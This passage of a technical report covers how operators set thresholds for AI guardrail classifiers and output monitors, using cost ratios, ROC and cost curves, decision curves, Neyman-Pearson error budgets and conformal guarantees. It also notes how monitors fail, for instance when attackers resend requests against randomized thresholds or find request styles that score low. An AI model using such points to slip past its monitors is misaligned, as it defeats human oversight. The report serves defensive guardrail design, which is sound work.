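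Stating a ratio also gives critics a specific number to dispute. A security professional who loses work to false positives and a hospital that fears ransomware can each propose a value for R and calculate whether their disagreement would change the threshold. If one proposes 500 and the other 5,000, it wouldn't, because the middle threshold is best at both values.

Finally, when the prevalence of harmful items changes, the operator can update the threshold without revisiting the value judgments behind the cost ratio. Elkan gives a formula for converting probabilities from one prevalence to another. It assumes that harmful and benign items each look the same as before, so it suits a surge in familiar attacks better than the arrival of a new kind of attack.

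### Scores, error rates and repeated attempts

An operator who applies the cutoff 1 / (1 + R) directly to scores needs them to be calibrated, especially near the cutoff. This is hard to check when R is large. With R at 1,000, the cutoff is about 0.1%. Among 10,000 items with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.1%, only about ten would be harmful, so checking calibration there would require labeling thousands of items. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audited models that return a probability for each of several options and found poor calibration in the tail, where an extreme cost ratio places the cutoff. They also cite earlier work in which, when the costs were unequal, acting on a model's probabilities could be worse than taking its top answer.

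Weak scores can make the formula useless. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested a fixed break-even rule for when software should route a support ticket itself and when it should abstain. In seven set-ups using a prompted language model's confidence, the rule abstained on every ticket. Choosing the threshold from labelled data worked better and lowered the modelled cost for all four trained classifiers. Elkan similarly advises finding the best cutoff by experiment when a classifier's scores are too extreme but rank items well.

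The break-even ratios in the running example use measured error rates and don't treat scores as probabilities. They are accurate only if those rates are. If the strict threshold actually missed 15% of harmful requests instead of 5%, it would prevent only half a miss more per day than the middle threshold, and the upper break-even ratio would be 18,000 instead of 6,000. An error that large in the measured miss rate is quite possible when the harmful test set is small or unrepresentative.

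The method also assumes that costs add up, so that ten misses are ten times as bad as one. This fails if an attacker needs only one answer, and the operator then needs to count successful attackers rather than missed requests. Suppose that one person makes all ten of a day's harmful requests and that each attempt is independent. The attacker then succeeds 99.9% of the time at the lenient threshold, 89% at the middle one and 40% at the strict one. Let S be the cost of one successful attack, measured in false positives. Switching the guardrail off is best for S below about 9,300, the middle threshold from there to about 18,300 and the strict one above that. The lenient threshold is never best, because it refuses 100 harmless requests a day and hardly ever stops the attacker.

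The harm from false positives may not be additive either. A thousand wrong refusals spread over a thousand users are a nuisance, but the same number falling on twenty virologists could make the system useless for their work. The formula also goes wrong when it favours refusing everything, because a service that answers nobody loses all its users, not just the individual answers.

Using a single R can also obscure differences between items. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one gains $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The ratio is then about 5 for a $100 payment and 42 for a $5,000 payment, so the bank should decline the first if the chance of fraud is above 15% and the second if it is above 2%. The bank knows the size of each payment, but a guardrail's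 operator seldom knows how much damage a particular request could do.

### When catastrophe dominates the average

R depends on the average harm from a miss, and a tiny chance of disaster can account for almost all of that average. Suppose a wrong refusal costs $1, an ordinary miss costs $100, and a miss has a very small chance of leading to a $10 billion disaster. If that chance is one in 100 million, it adds $100 to the average, R is 200, and the lenient threshold is best. At one in 10 million, R is 1,100 and the middle threshold is best. At one in a million, R is 10,100 and the strict threshold is best. The operator's choice depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Informed people could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100, which is less than the spread in Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism deaths.

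Testing can't settle such a question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean test result should shift someone's beliefs. By its formula, 100,000 independent trials with no harmful results would reduce the odds that the harm rate is one in 100,000, rather than one in 200,000, by only about 40%. The chances in the disaster example are at least ten times smaller, and nobody can run trials of real attacks.

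In the worst case, the average loss is infinite. If disasters ten times as large are always at least a tenth as likely, each tenfold step in size adds at least as much to the average as the step before, and the total grows without limit. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that something like this happens when people try to estimate the cost of global warming. There is too little past experience of extreme events to rule out a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of worse outcomes falls off slowly. Under common assumptions about how much people dislike losses, the expected loss is then infinite. Weitzman gets a finite answer only by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, much as economists put a value on a statistical life, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen.

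In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) argues that this conclusion needs very strong assumptions. He points out that anyone who accepts them should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small its chance of hitting Earth. Societies don't behave like that, and few people think they should. Nordhaus distinguishes cases where the best policy keeps changing as planners consider ever rarer events from cases where rare events matter a great deal but it eventually stops changing. Extreme outcomes also don't affect the decision if no available policy can prevent them, so a guardrail's operator should count only the disasters that blocking a request would avert. If the attackers most able to cause a catastrophe are also most able to get around the guardrail, R could be much lower than the size of the catastrophe suggests.

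Nordhaus is right that the average must be finite for a guardrail, because no attack can kill more people than are alive, but a finite average can still be useless. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million and a wrong refusal costs $1, a one in a trillion chance that a miss ends humanity adds 80,000 to R, which is enough on its own to justify the strict threshold. A chance of one in 10 billion adds 8 million, enough for the formula to imply refusing every request, while a chance of one in a quadrillion adds only 80. An operator could not determine from any evidence which of these chances is closest to the truth.

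### A rough ratio or a hidden one

Defenders of the method can reply that an operator who refuses to state a ratio still acts on one. Rudner warned that scientists who ignore their value decisions make them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". An operator who says the cost of a bioweapon can't be quantified and then leaves the threshold at its default has still decided how many harmless requests to refuse for each harmful one stopped. Stating a rough ratio at least lets other people see and challenge that decision.

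This reply is strongest when the operator needs only a rough figure. In the running example, the middle threshold is best over a twentyfold range of R, so an operator who is confident only that R is between 1,000 and 5,000 can choose it. An operator who can only narrow R to between 1,000 and 50,000 can't choose between the middle and strict thresholds this way, and picking a single number from that range would make the choice look better founded than it is.

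## Narrowing the range of plausible cost ratios

In the running example, an operator who can only place R between 1,000 and 50,000 can still rule out switching the guardrail off, refusing every request, and using the lenient threshold. That leaves the middle and strict thresholds, so the operator only needs to know whether R is above 6,000, the break-even ratio between the two.

With three thresholds, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Real classifiers can have hundreds of thresholds, and an operator may be comparing several classifiers. Researchers in machine learning and medicine have developed graphs for doing the same elimination with larger sets.

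### The ROC convex hull

In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett show how to find every threshold that could be best at some cost ratio. The operator plots each threshold on the ROC graph and adds two corner points, for flagging nothing and flagging everything. A string stretched over the top of the points from one corner to the other would trace the upper edge of their convex hull. A threshold where the string bends is best for some combination of R and prevalence, while a threshold below the string is never best.

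In the running example, the string has four straight pieces, with slopes of about 5,000, 333, 17 and 0.05. Dividing 99,999, the number of benign requests per harmful one, by each slope gives the break-even ratios already calculated: 20, 300, 6,000 and about 2 million. An operator with a range for R converts it to a range of slopes, here from 100 down to 2, and keeps the thresholds where the string's slope passes through that range.

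Suppose the operator considers a fourth threshold that refuses 0.5% of benign requests and misses 15% of harmful ones. Both rates lie between those of the middle and strict thresholds, but one of those two thresholds is always better than the fourth, whatever the value of R. The fourth beats the middle threshold only if R is above 8,000, and it beats the strict one only if R is below 5,000.

The operator could do better by applying the strict threshold to a random four-ninths of requests and the middle threshold to the rest. This would still refuse 0.5% of benign requests but would catch 86.7% of harmful ones instead of 85%. Provost and Fawcett prove that such mixtures can reach any point on the string. But an attacker whose request scored between the two thresholds could keep resending it until it got through the guardrail.

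The hull is only as reliable as the measured error rates. With 300 harmful test examples, the gap between 85% and 86.7% is five examples. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* warns that the best threshold can be unstable in small to moderate samples. The operator should therefore discard only thresholds that fall clearly below the hull.

Provost and Fawcett also give an example in which rough cost estimates are enough to choose a classifier. Benign cases outnumber positive ones by five to one. A false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250, so R is between 10 and 25. One classifier is best throughout that range, and only its threshold needs fine tuning. With a wider range of slopes, any of three classifiers could be best.

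### Cost curves

The hull shows which thresholds could be best but makes it hard to see how much worse the others are. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, redraw the same information so that each threshold becomes a straight line:

relative cost = miss rate × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

where x = (prevalence × R) / (prevalence × R + 1 − prevalence)

The relative cost is 0 for a classifier that makes no errors and 1 for a classifier that gets everything wrong. Only false positives matter at the left edge of the graph, where x is 0, and only misses matter at the right edge. The best threshold at any x is the one with the lowest line, and the vertical gap between two lines is how much relative cost an operator would add by choosing the worse threshold.

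These gaps are small near a break-even ratio. If the operator knows only that R is between 5,000 and 7,000, they can't tell whether the middle or the strict threshold is better, but either would cost at most about 14% more than the best choice. Over the full range of 1,000 to 50,000, a wrong choice could cost about three times as much as the right one, so further discussion of R would be worth much more in that case.

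The horizontal axis also combines the two unknowns, R and prevalence. In the running example, the strict threshold beats the middle one when R multiplied by the number of harmful requests a day is above 60,000. Someone who estimates that R is between 1,000 and 5,000 and that there are 5 to 10 harmful requests a day gets a product of at most 50,000, so they can choose the middle threshold. If there could be 20 harmful requests a day, the product could reach 100,000, and either threshold could be the better choice.

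Cost curves make it easy to check whether a classifier is worth using at all. Drummond and Holte approximately re-created a published experiment on sonar data that had tested cost ratios up to 10. At ratios of 5 and 10, none of their decision trees did better than giving every item the same label.

When harm is rare, plotting R itself on a logarithmic scale makes the graph harder to misread than plotting x. Drummond and Holte see no need for a logarithmic scale because x always runs from 0 to 1. In the running example, though, the middle threshold is best only for x between about 0.003 and 0.057, and the strict one is best from there to 0.95. A reader who glanced at a graph of x would conclude that the strict threshold was nearly always right.

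### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced a medical version of the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would intervene, which equals the cutoff 1 / (1 + R). *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would order a biopsy only if the risk of serious prostate cancer were at least 10%, which implies an R of 9.

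A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. In this report's terms, the formula is:

net benefit = prevalence × share of harmful items caught − (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate / R

Net benefit is measured in true positives. Vickers and colleagues describe a test that finds 40% of serious cancers and wrongly flags 10% of men without one, in a group where 10% have serious cancer. Among 100 men, it finds four cancers and raises nine false alarms. If R is 9, the false alarms cancel out one of the cancers found, so the net benefit is three per 100 men. Biopsying everyone would find all ten cancers but cause 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero.

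For the guardrail, multiplying by daily traffic gives the number of harmful requests caught minus the number of false positives divided by R.

| R | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| 3,000 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| 6,000 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 12,000 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 50,000 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.3 |

When R is 3,000, the middle threshold is as good as a perfect filter that stops 7.7 harmful requests a day and never refuses a harmless one. The strict threshold catches more harmful requests than the middle one, but its extra false positives outweigh this benefit until R reaches 6,000.

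In medicine, a rough range is often enough. In Vickers and colleagues' prostate example, a statistical model beats biopsying everyone unless the threshold probability is below 2% or 3%, and they think it would be unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before doing a biopsy. Doctors who think missing a cancer is anywhere from 4 to about 30 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should therefore all use the model. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* reports that the tested models improved on existing screening criteria for anyone who thinks missing a detectable cancer is between 5 and 999 times as bad as an unnecessary screening.

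Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that decision curves and one kind of cost curve always favour the same model at a given ratio. Both curves normally assume calibrated scores, but the guardrail table doesn't require them. Millard and colleagues also warn against comparing or averaging net benefit across ratios without further assumptions. In the table, for example, the strict threshold's net benefit rises from −0.5 to 9.3, although it makes the same mistakes in every row.

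### The trouble with averaging over every ratio

Many researchers nevertheless compare classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, which covers every threshold. In a 1999 objection quoted by Drummond and Holte, Niall Adams and David Hand call an average over all cost ratios "worthless" if two ROC curves cross and the operator knows which side of the crossing the true ratio is on.

In the running example, joining the operating points with straight lines gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.974. A second classifier could perform equally well at the strict threshold, catch only 9.5% of harmful requests instead of 80% at the middle threshold's false positive rate, and still have an area of 0.970. Almost all of the area comes from thresholds that refuse more than 1% of benign requests, and few operators would consider those thresholds.

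Hand made a deeper criticism in 2009. If operators always use the best threshold for their cost ratio, the area corresponds to an average cost over all ratios, but the classifier determines how much weight each ratio gets, even though how bad a miss is doesn't depend on the classifier. The weight on a range of ratios equals the share of traffic whose probability of harm falls between the matching cutoffs. For R between 1,000 and 50,000, those cutoffs are about one in 1,000 and one in 50,000. If 1% of traffic falls between them under one classifier and 20% under another, that range gets a weight of 1% for the first classifier and 20% for the second.

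Hand's alternative, the H-measure, weights the cost ratios the same way for every classifier. It averages the cost over all ratios and rescales the result so that 0 means no better than treating every item alike and 1 means perfect classification. Somebody still has to choose the weights. Hand's original default peaks where the two errors are equally bad and puts only about three millionths of its weight on ratios above 1,000, so an operator guarding against rare catastrophes would have to replace it.

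Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the inconsistency comes from assuming that operators always pick the best threshold. If operators instead flag a fixed share of traffic, and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the area tracks average cost in the same way for all classifiers. This removes the inconsistency but doesn't help a guardrail's operator much, since nobody would flag half of all traffic. A simpler defence is that the area measures how well a classifier ranks items, not cost, which is how Drummond and Holte describe it.

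When choosing a threshold, it makes more sense to consider only plausible cost ratios. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* recommends this for medicine and gives the example of threshold probabilities from 5% to 20%, which correspond to R between 4 and 19.

### Does the best threshold move when costs change?

Some recent AI studies vary the costs and check whether the best choice changes. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that reads an AI agent's plan and then allows it, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or sends it back for revision. They tried 25 combinations of costs, in which an unsafe approval cost between 0.2 and 200 times as much as an unnecessary intervention. The same pair of thresholds was best under all 25.

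This result is less reassuring than it looks because the guardrail's fixed rules, not its risk score, determined which plans it stopped. It therefore caught about 94% of unsafe plans at every threshold, and the thresholds mainly affected whether it blocked a plan or asked for confirmation. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that costs could matter on a test set with more borderline plans.

Costs mattered much more in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, which tested 16 combinations of the cost of human triage and the cost of sending a ticket to the wrong team. In 15 of them, it chose a confidence threshold for routing tickets automatically, ranging from 0.22 to 0.88. The threshold stayed at 0.65 when a wrong route cost between 5 and about 7 times as much as triage, and at 0.79 when it cost between about 13 and 20 times as much. A manager who knew only that the ratio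 was between 5 and 20 would have to narrow it further, for example to one of these ranges, before choosing a threshold.

A best threshold can also look stable because researchers searched too narrow a range. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) studied when software should call a language model, and reports that the best threshold was stable while the price of a call varied a hundredfold. For one kind of trigger, however, the best threshold was the lowest value tested, so a search that included lower values might have found that it changed with the price. For another kind, the best threshold roughly doubled when the price rose from 5 to 10.

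Sometimes the same method is best across a range of costs, even if its threshold would change. *DATUM* (2026) compared ways of checking language models' spatial reasoning, assuming that a missed error costs as much as 1 to 200 manual reviews. Of the automated methods, the same one was cheapest except near the bottom of that range, but reviewing everything by hand became cheaper once misses were costly enough.

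### Asking people for a ratio

All of these tools need a plausible range for R. Doctors can sometimes infer one from what their colleagues do, which *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* calls relatively straightforward, but AI guardrails have no comparable body of settled practice. Researchers can also choose a range themselves. For example, *Utility of pre‐operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri‐operative blood tests* considers accepting between 99 and 999 unnecessary sets of blood tests to identify one patient who needs a transfusion. Researchers can also ask specialists, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a case where they consulted psychiatrists about the relevant thresholds for a model of recovery from psychosis.

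The question needs a numerical answer. In interviews for *Navigating the Complexity of Lung Cancer Surveillance Practices*, most clinicians preferred a tool that erred towards false positives, though one warned about too many biopsies of benign growths. The majority's preference shows that they think a false negative is worse than a false positive, which means R is above 1 in their view, but it doesn't show whether they would put R at 2 or 2,000.

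Vickers and colleagues suggest that an interviewer start with extreme cases. Almost everyone would decline a biopsy at a 1% risk of serious cancer and accept one at 99%, so the interviewer moves inwards from both ends until the doctor is unsure. For a guardrail, the interviewer could ask how many harmless requests someone would block in order to stop one harmful request, starting from one and from a million.

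If only one break-even ratio is in doubt, a yes-or-no question is enough: "Would you refuse 6,000 more harmless requests to stop one more harmful one?" The word "more" matters because the middle threshold already catches most of the harmful requests that the strict one does, and the strict one refuses 6,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Someone whose ratio is 2,000 would reject that trade, but might accept the strict threshold if told only its overall average of about 1,050 harmless requests refused for each harmful one caught. The interviewer should also say what kind of harm is at stake and what happens to a user whose request is refused.

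People can give very different answers even to a clear question. In a survey published in the *BMJ* in 2000, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues asked 479 American women with no reported history of breast cancer how many false positive mammograms would be reasonable for each life saved. About 37% of the women gave a figure below 500, 26% gave one from 500 up to 10,000, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. The answers of the lowest and highest groups therefore differed by at least a factor of 20. Having had a false positive made little difference. Of the 76 women who had received one, 39% would tolerate 10,000 or more.

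An operator could put the same question to a panel that includes people whose work the guardrail interrupts and people whom an attack would endanger. The choice of threshold can depend on how the operator combines their answers. Suppose four panellists answer 500, 2,000, 4,000 and 40,000. The first three answers each imply the middle threshold, as does the median of 3,000. The average is 11,625, which implies the strict threshold, but only because of one person's answer. Reporting how many answers fall on each side of 6,000 would show the disagreement.

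### When the range doesn't settle the choice

An operator cannot use these tools to choose between two thresholds if the plausible range includes their break-even ratio. A better estimate of prevalence sometimes helps by moving the break-even ratio outside the range. At one harmful request a day, for example, the break-even ratio is 60,000, so an operator with a range of 1,000 to 50,000 could rule out the strict threshold. More often, the operator will need a rule for choosing a threshold when the cost ratio is known only as a range, such as picking the threshold whose worst possible cost is smallest.

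Some people refuse to make the trade at all. In the mammography survey, 62% of the women didn't want to take false positives into account when deciding about screening. Some people would likewise say that no number of refused requests could outweigh a death. Taken literally, that answer makes R infinite, which means the operator should refuse every request. But anyone who would object to closing the service accepts some trade, and the interviewer can look for it with less extreme questions.

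Others may understand the trade and still think it is the wrong question. Someone who thinks reading private conversations violates rights may not accept that preventing enough harm would make up for it. If pressed for a ratio, that person would give a number they don't believe in. They might still be willing to say how many innocent users' conversations a monitor may expose, which the operator could use as a limit.

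## Fixing an error budget

An operator who can't quantify how bad an error is can still set an error budget by capping how often that error happens and then making the other one as rare as possible. In the running example, an operator who will refuse at most 0.1% of harmless requests has to reject the strict threshold and should choose the middle one, which misses fewer harmful requests than the third. An operator who will miss at most 10% of harmful requests has to use the strict threshold, however many harmless ones it refuses. Neither operator needs to know R or the prevalence.

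### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, solved an idealized version of this problem. They doubted that a statistical test could show whether a particular hypothesis was true, so they looked for rules that would keep a scientist from being wrong too often in the long run. They fixed the rate at which a rule rejects true hypotheses, then asked which rule with that rate accepts false ones least often. For a guardrail, the hypothesis is that a request is harmless, and rejecting it means flagging the request.

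The best rule for a fixed error budget uses the likelihood ratio, as the cost-ratio rule does. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* gives the modern statement that the likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful of all tests with the same significance level. So an operator who flags the requests with the highest likelihood ratios until the false positive budget runs out will catch as many harmful requests as any rule could within that budget.

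This works for the same reason that a shopper with a fixed budget should buy the best bargains first. Suppose there are four kinds of requests and the operator may flag at most 0.1% of benign ones.

| Kind of request | Share of benign requests | Share of harmful requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | 40% | 2,000 |
| B | 0.08% | 40% | 500 |
| C | 0.10% | 15% | 150 |
| D | 99.80% | 5% | 0.05 |

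Flagging A and B uses the whole budget and catches 80% of harmful requests. Flagging only C also uses the whole budget but catches just 15%. To flag any of C or D within the budget, a rule has to leave out some of A or B, and each such swap catches fewer harmful requests for the same number of false positives. Neyman and Pearson's proof generalizes this argument.

The lemma assumes that the operator knows the exact likelihood ratios, but a real operator has only the classifier's scores. If the scores rank requests in the same order as the likelihood ratios, a single threshold that just meets the cap is the best possible rule. If the classifier scores some of C above some of B, any threshold wastes part of the budget, and the operator needs a better classifier to avoid this.

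### Why a threshold can pass the test and break the cap

If the threshold is set so that the classifier flags exactly the permitted share of a sample of benign requests, its true error rate will exceed the cap about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) show this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets, set a threshold on each so that the observed error rate was at most 5%, and calculated the true error rate of each threshold. About half of the true rates were below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

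The highest scores in a sample of benign requests vary by chance. When they are too low, a threshold based on them is also too low, and the classifier flags too many benign requests in live traffic. Suppose an operator caps the false positive rate at 0.1% and sets the threshold so that the classifier flags ten requests in a sample of 10,000 benign ones. The true false positive rate will probably be between 0.06% and 0.17%, and there is a 58% chance that it is above the cap.

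Overshoots can be much larger. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used language models to screen email for phishing, with thresholds set on a validation set to cap the false positive rate at 1%. On new emails, the rate was 0.8% for BERT, a small model trained for the task, 1.5% for GPT-4o and 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain a 4% rate. The paper attributes the overshoot mostly to coarse scores. Claude gave only 11 different values, so moving the threshold by one step flagged or unflagged a large block of emails at once.

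### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li's remedy leaves a safety margin and calculates how large it has to be. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces scores. The operator chooses a cap, α, and a tolerated chance of breaking it, δ, and then follows four steps:

1. Hold out n examples of the class whose errors the cap limits, and don't use them for training.
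2. Score them with the finished classifier and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each position k in the list, calculate the chance that using the k-th score as the threshold would break the cap.
4. Choose the lowest position for which that chance is at most δ.

The third step needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. Picture the ideal threshold, which exactly a share α of all benign requests score above. The k-th score in the sample can fall below this ideal only if at least k of the n held-out requests do. Each of them does so with probability 1 − α, so the calculation is the same as for repeated tosses of a biased coin:

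chance of breaking the cap ≤ Σ (n choose j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

The most cautious choice is the highest score in the sample, where k equals n and the sum reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. If even that is larger than δ, the sample is too small to support the cap. The operator therefore needs at least:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

For a 0.1% cap with 95% confidence, this comes to 2,995 benign requests. A 1% cap takes 299, and a 0.01% cap takes 29,956. (The rule of three gives almost the same figures, because it rests on the same calculation.)

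An operator with only the minimum sample of benign requests will miss more harm than one with a larger sample. With the minimum of 2,995 requests, the threshold has to sit at the highest benign score, and the true false positive rate will average about 0.03%, a third of the cap. With 10,000 requests, the algorithm allows the classifier to flag four of them, and the average rises to 0.05%. With 100,000, it allows 83 flags, and the average is 0.084%. If the ROC curve in the running example is straight between the lenient and middle thresholds, going from 10,000 to 100,000 benign requests would prevent about one more miss a day. Benign requests are cheap, so enlarging the sample costs less than most other safety improvements.

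### An average guarantee or a nearly certain one

Conformal risk control is a less cautious alternative. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the threshold so that the average error stays within the cap. For a cap on false positives, the rule is:

(flags in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra one is the next request, counted as if the classifier had wrongly flagged it. If that request comes from the same source as the sample, it is as likely to be flagged as any request in the sample, so the chance of flagging it is at most α on average.

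Here are the three rules for a sample of 10,000 benign requests and a 0.1% cap.

| Rule | Flags allowed in the sample | Average true false positive rate | Chance of breaking the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the observed rate to the cap | 10 | 0.11% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 0.10% | 46% |
| Umbrella algorithm, 95% confidence | 4 | 0.05% | 3% |

Conformal risk control limits the average error over many samples, but an operator has only one sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% cap on the share of a tumour that an image classifier could miss. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits exceeded 10%. In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider a chance of around 50% of exceeding the cap too high when one error is much worse than the other. They used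 the umbrella algorithm to screen molecules for toxicity, after finding that neural networks without it could exceed the cap in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments.

An operator who recalibrates every week can probably accept a guarantee that holds only on average, since the overshoots and undershoots will roughly cancel. An operator who has promised users or a regulator a maximum error rate should prefer the umbrella algorithm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the average guarantee with a high-probability one on monitors that check a model's output as it appears. The average version caught more of the wrong answers in the tests on mathematical reasoning, as expected from its looser threshold.

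Neither rule makes up for a weak classifier. In the same study, the researchers tuned the underlying classifier on the training portion of one data set, and the monitors caught nearly all the harmful output in that data set. The monitors caught less than 80% in red-team conversations scored by Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety model.

The original form of conformal risk control also requires an error measure that never rises as the threshold moves in one direction. False positives and misses each meet this condition, but a combined loss that counts both can rise and fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to such losses and to rules with several adjustable settings.

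### What the guarantees assume

All these calculations assume that the held-out examples are a fair sample of what the classifier will see in use. If the cap is very small, even a slight mismatch can push the false positive rate far above it. Bista and colleagues show that with a cap of α, the true rate can be as high as α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the two sources of examples (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event). An ε of one percentage point would hardly matter to an operator with a 10% cap, but with a 0.1% cap it could raise the false positive rate to 1.1%, which is 11 times the cap.

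Labels can also be wrong. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) found that the umbrella algorithm still keeps the error rate under the cap when the held-out sample contains some mislabelled examples from the other class, but becomes far too cautious. In the paper's illustration, the cap is 5% and 15% of the held-out examples are mislabelled. These examples have high scores, which push the threshold up until the true rate of the capped error is only about 0.6%. The other error rate rises from 36% to 70%.

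This hardly matters for a guardrail with the running example's prevalence, because harmful requests would make up only 0.001% of a random sample of traffic, a hundredth of a 0.1% cap. It would matter a lot for a monitor of AI agents if one action in a thousand were harmful. Those actions could use up the entire budget, and the operator would then loosen the threshold and let them through.

Yao and colleagues correct for this, but their method needs experts to supply a lower bound on the amount of mislabelling. Using an estimate instead loses the guarantee, even if the estimate is right on average. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) shows how to estimate the mislabelling from the data, and proves that this is impossible without some assumption about how the classes differ, because many combinations of true classes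 and labelling errors would produce the same data. For a guardrail, rechecking the labels of the few dozen highest-scoring items in the benign sample is simpler and probably more reliable.

### What the budget covers

A 0.1% cap on false positives is ambiguous until the operator specifies the denominator. Schirmer and colleagues use the share of safe conversations or answers in which the monitor raises an alarm at any point. A monitor that checks a conversation ten times, with a false positive rate of 0.1% each time, could interrupt up to 1% of harmless conversations. False positives from separate classifiers add up in the same way. To guarantee that guardrails for biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and fraud together refuse at most 0.1% of harmless requests, an operator has to keep the sum of their false positive rates at or below 0.1%.

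Suppose 1% of harmless requests are about biology and all the guardrail's false positives fall there. A 0.1% cap across all harmless requests would then allow the guardrail to refuse one in ten harmless biology questions. Bista and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't cover subgroups. An operator can set a separate cap for biology questions, but a 0.1% cap would require a sample of another 2,995 harmless biology questions.

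### Which error to cap

Statisticians usually cap the rate of the more serious error. Tong, Feng and Li give the example of cancer diagnosis, where telling a sick patient that they are healthy is worse than the reverse. They also forecast state-led mass killings, capping the rate of missed killings. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations came before the start of one. With half of those 60 held out to set the threshold, the algorithm can't support a cap below about 7% at 90% confidence. The researchers suggest a 20% cap for forecasters who want a false alarm rate of no more than 40%.

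By this logic, a guardrail against biological weapons should cap misses, but AI developers often cap false positives instead. The main obstacle to capping misses is that attackers try to evade the classifier, and a cap holds only for requests like those used to set it. Benign users don't try to evade the classifier, so a cap on false positives is much more likely to hold. The number of examples is a smaller obstacle, since 59 harmful requests are enough for a 5% cap on misses with 95% confidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper on Anthropic's guardrails, used about 7,000 red-team exchanges to compare classifiers. In principle, that many could support a cap of about 0.04%, but only for requests like the red-teamers' own.

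Some statisticians deal with scarce examples by assuming the scores follow a particular distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer data set with 31 patients of the rarer type, about half the 59 that the umbrella algorithm needs for a 5% cap. Their alternative assumes that the measurements follow bell curves and needs no minimum sample size. That assumption is reasonable for many medical measurements, but for a guardrail it would mean guessing how attackers behave in the part of the distribution where nobody has examples.

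Capping false positives can let misses, the dangerous error, grow unnoticed. If attackers find a style of request that the classifier scores low, the false positive rate stays at 0.1% and the operator appears to be within budget. If the operator had capped misses instead and kept adding new attacks to the test set, the same discovery would force the threshold down, and the increase in refusals would be hard to overlook. An operator who caps false positives should therefore also set a minimum for the share of red-team examples caught. If no threshold meets both limits, the classifier isn't good enough, as in the running example, where no threshold keeps false positives to 0.1% and misses to 10%.

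### Caps set by reviewer capacity

For monitors, the number of people available to read flags often sets the cap. Ten reviewers who each read 100 flagged conversations a day could just about keep up with the middle threshold, which produces 1,008. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. At a false positive rate of 1%, analysts would have to read about 500 legitimate emails a day, and at 1.5%, about 750. That difference would barely show up in a test with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails.

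The choice of cap should start from this arithmetic. *ConformalGuard* sends an email to an analyst or takes stronger action if the email looks more suspicious than about 90% of legitimate ones. For the same security team, that could mean nearly 5,000 legitimate emails a day, ten times the workload in the paper's example.

Review capacity is a firm limit in the short run, and flags that nobody reads don't prevent harm. But the number of reviewers is itself a decision about how much safety is worth, and an operator who treats it as fixed never has to ask whether another reviewer would catch enough to justify the salary. Capacity also limits correct flags along with false ones. During a wave of attacks, a monitor that always sends reviewers its 1,000 highest-scoring items would have to raise its threshold, even though more of the items below it were harmful.

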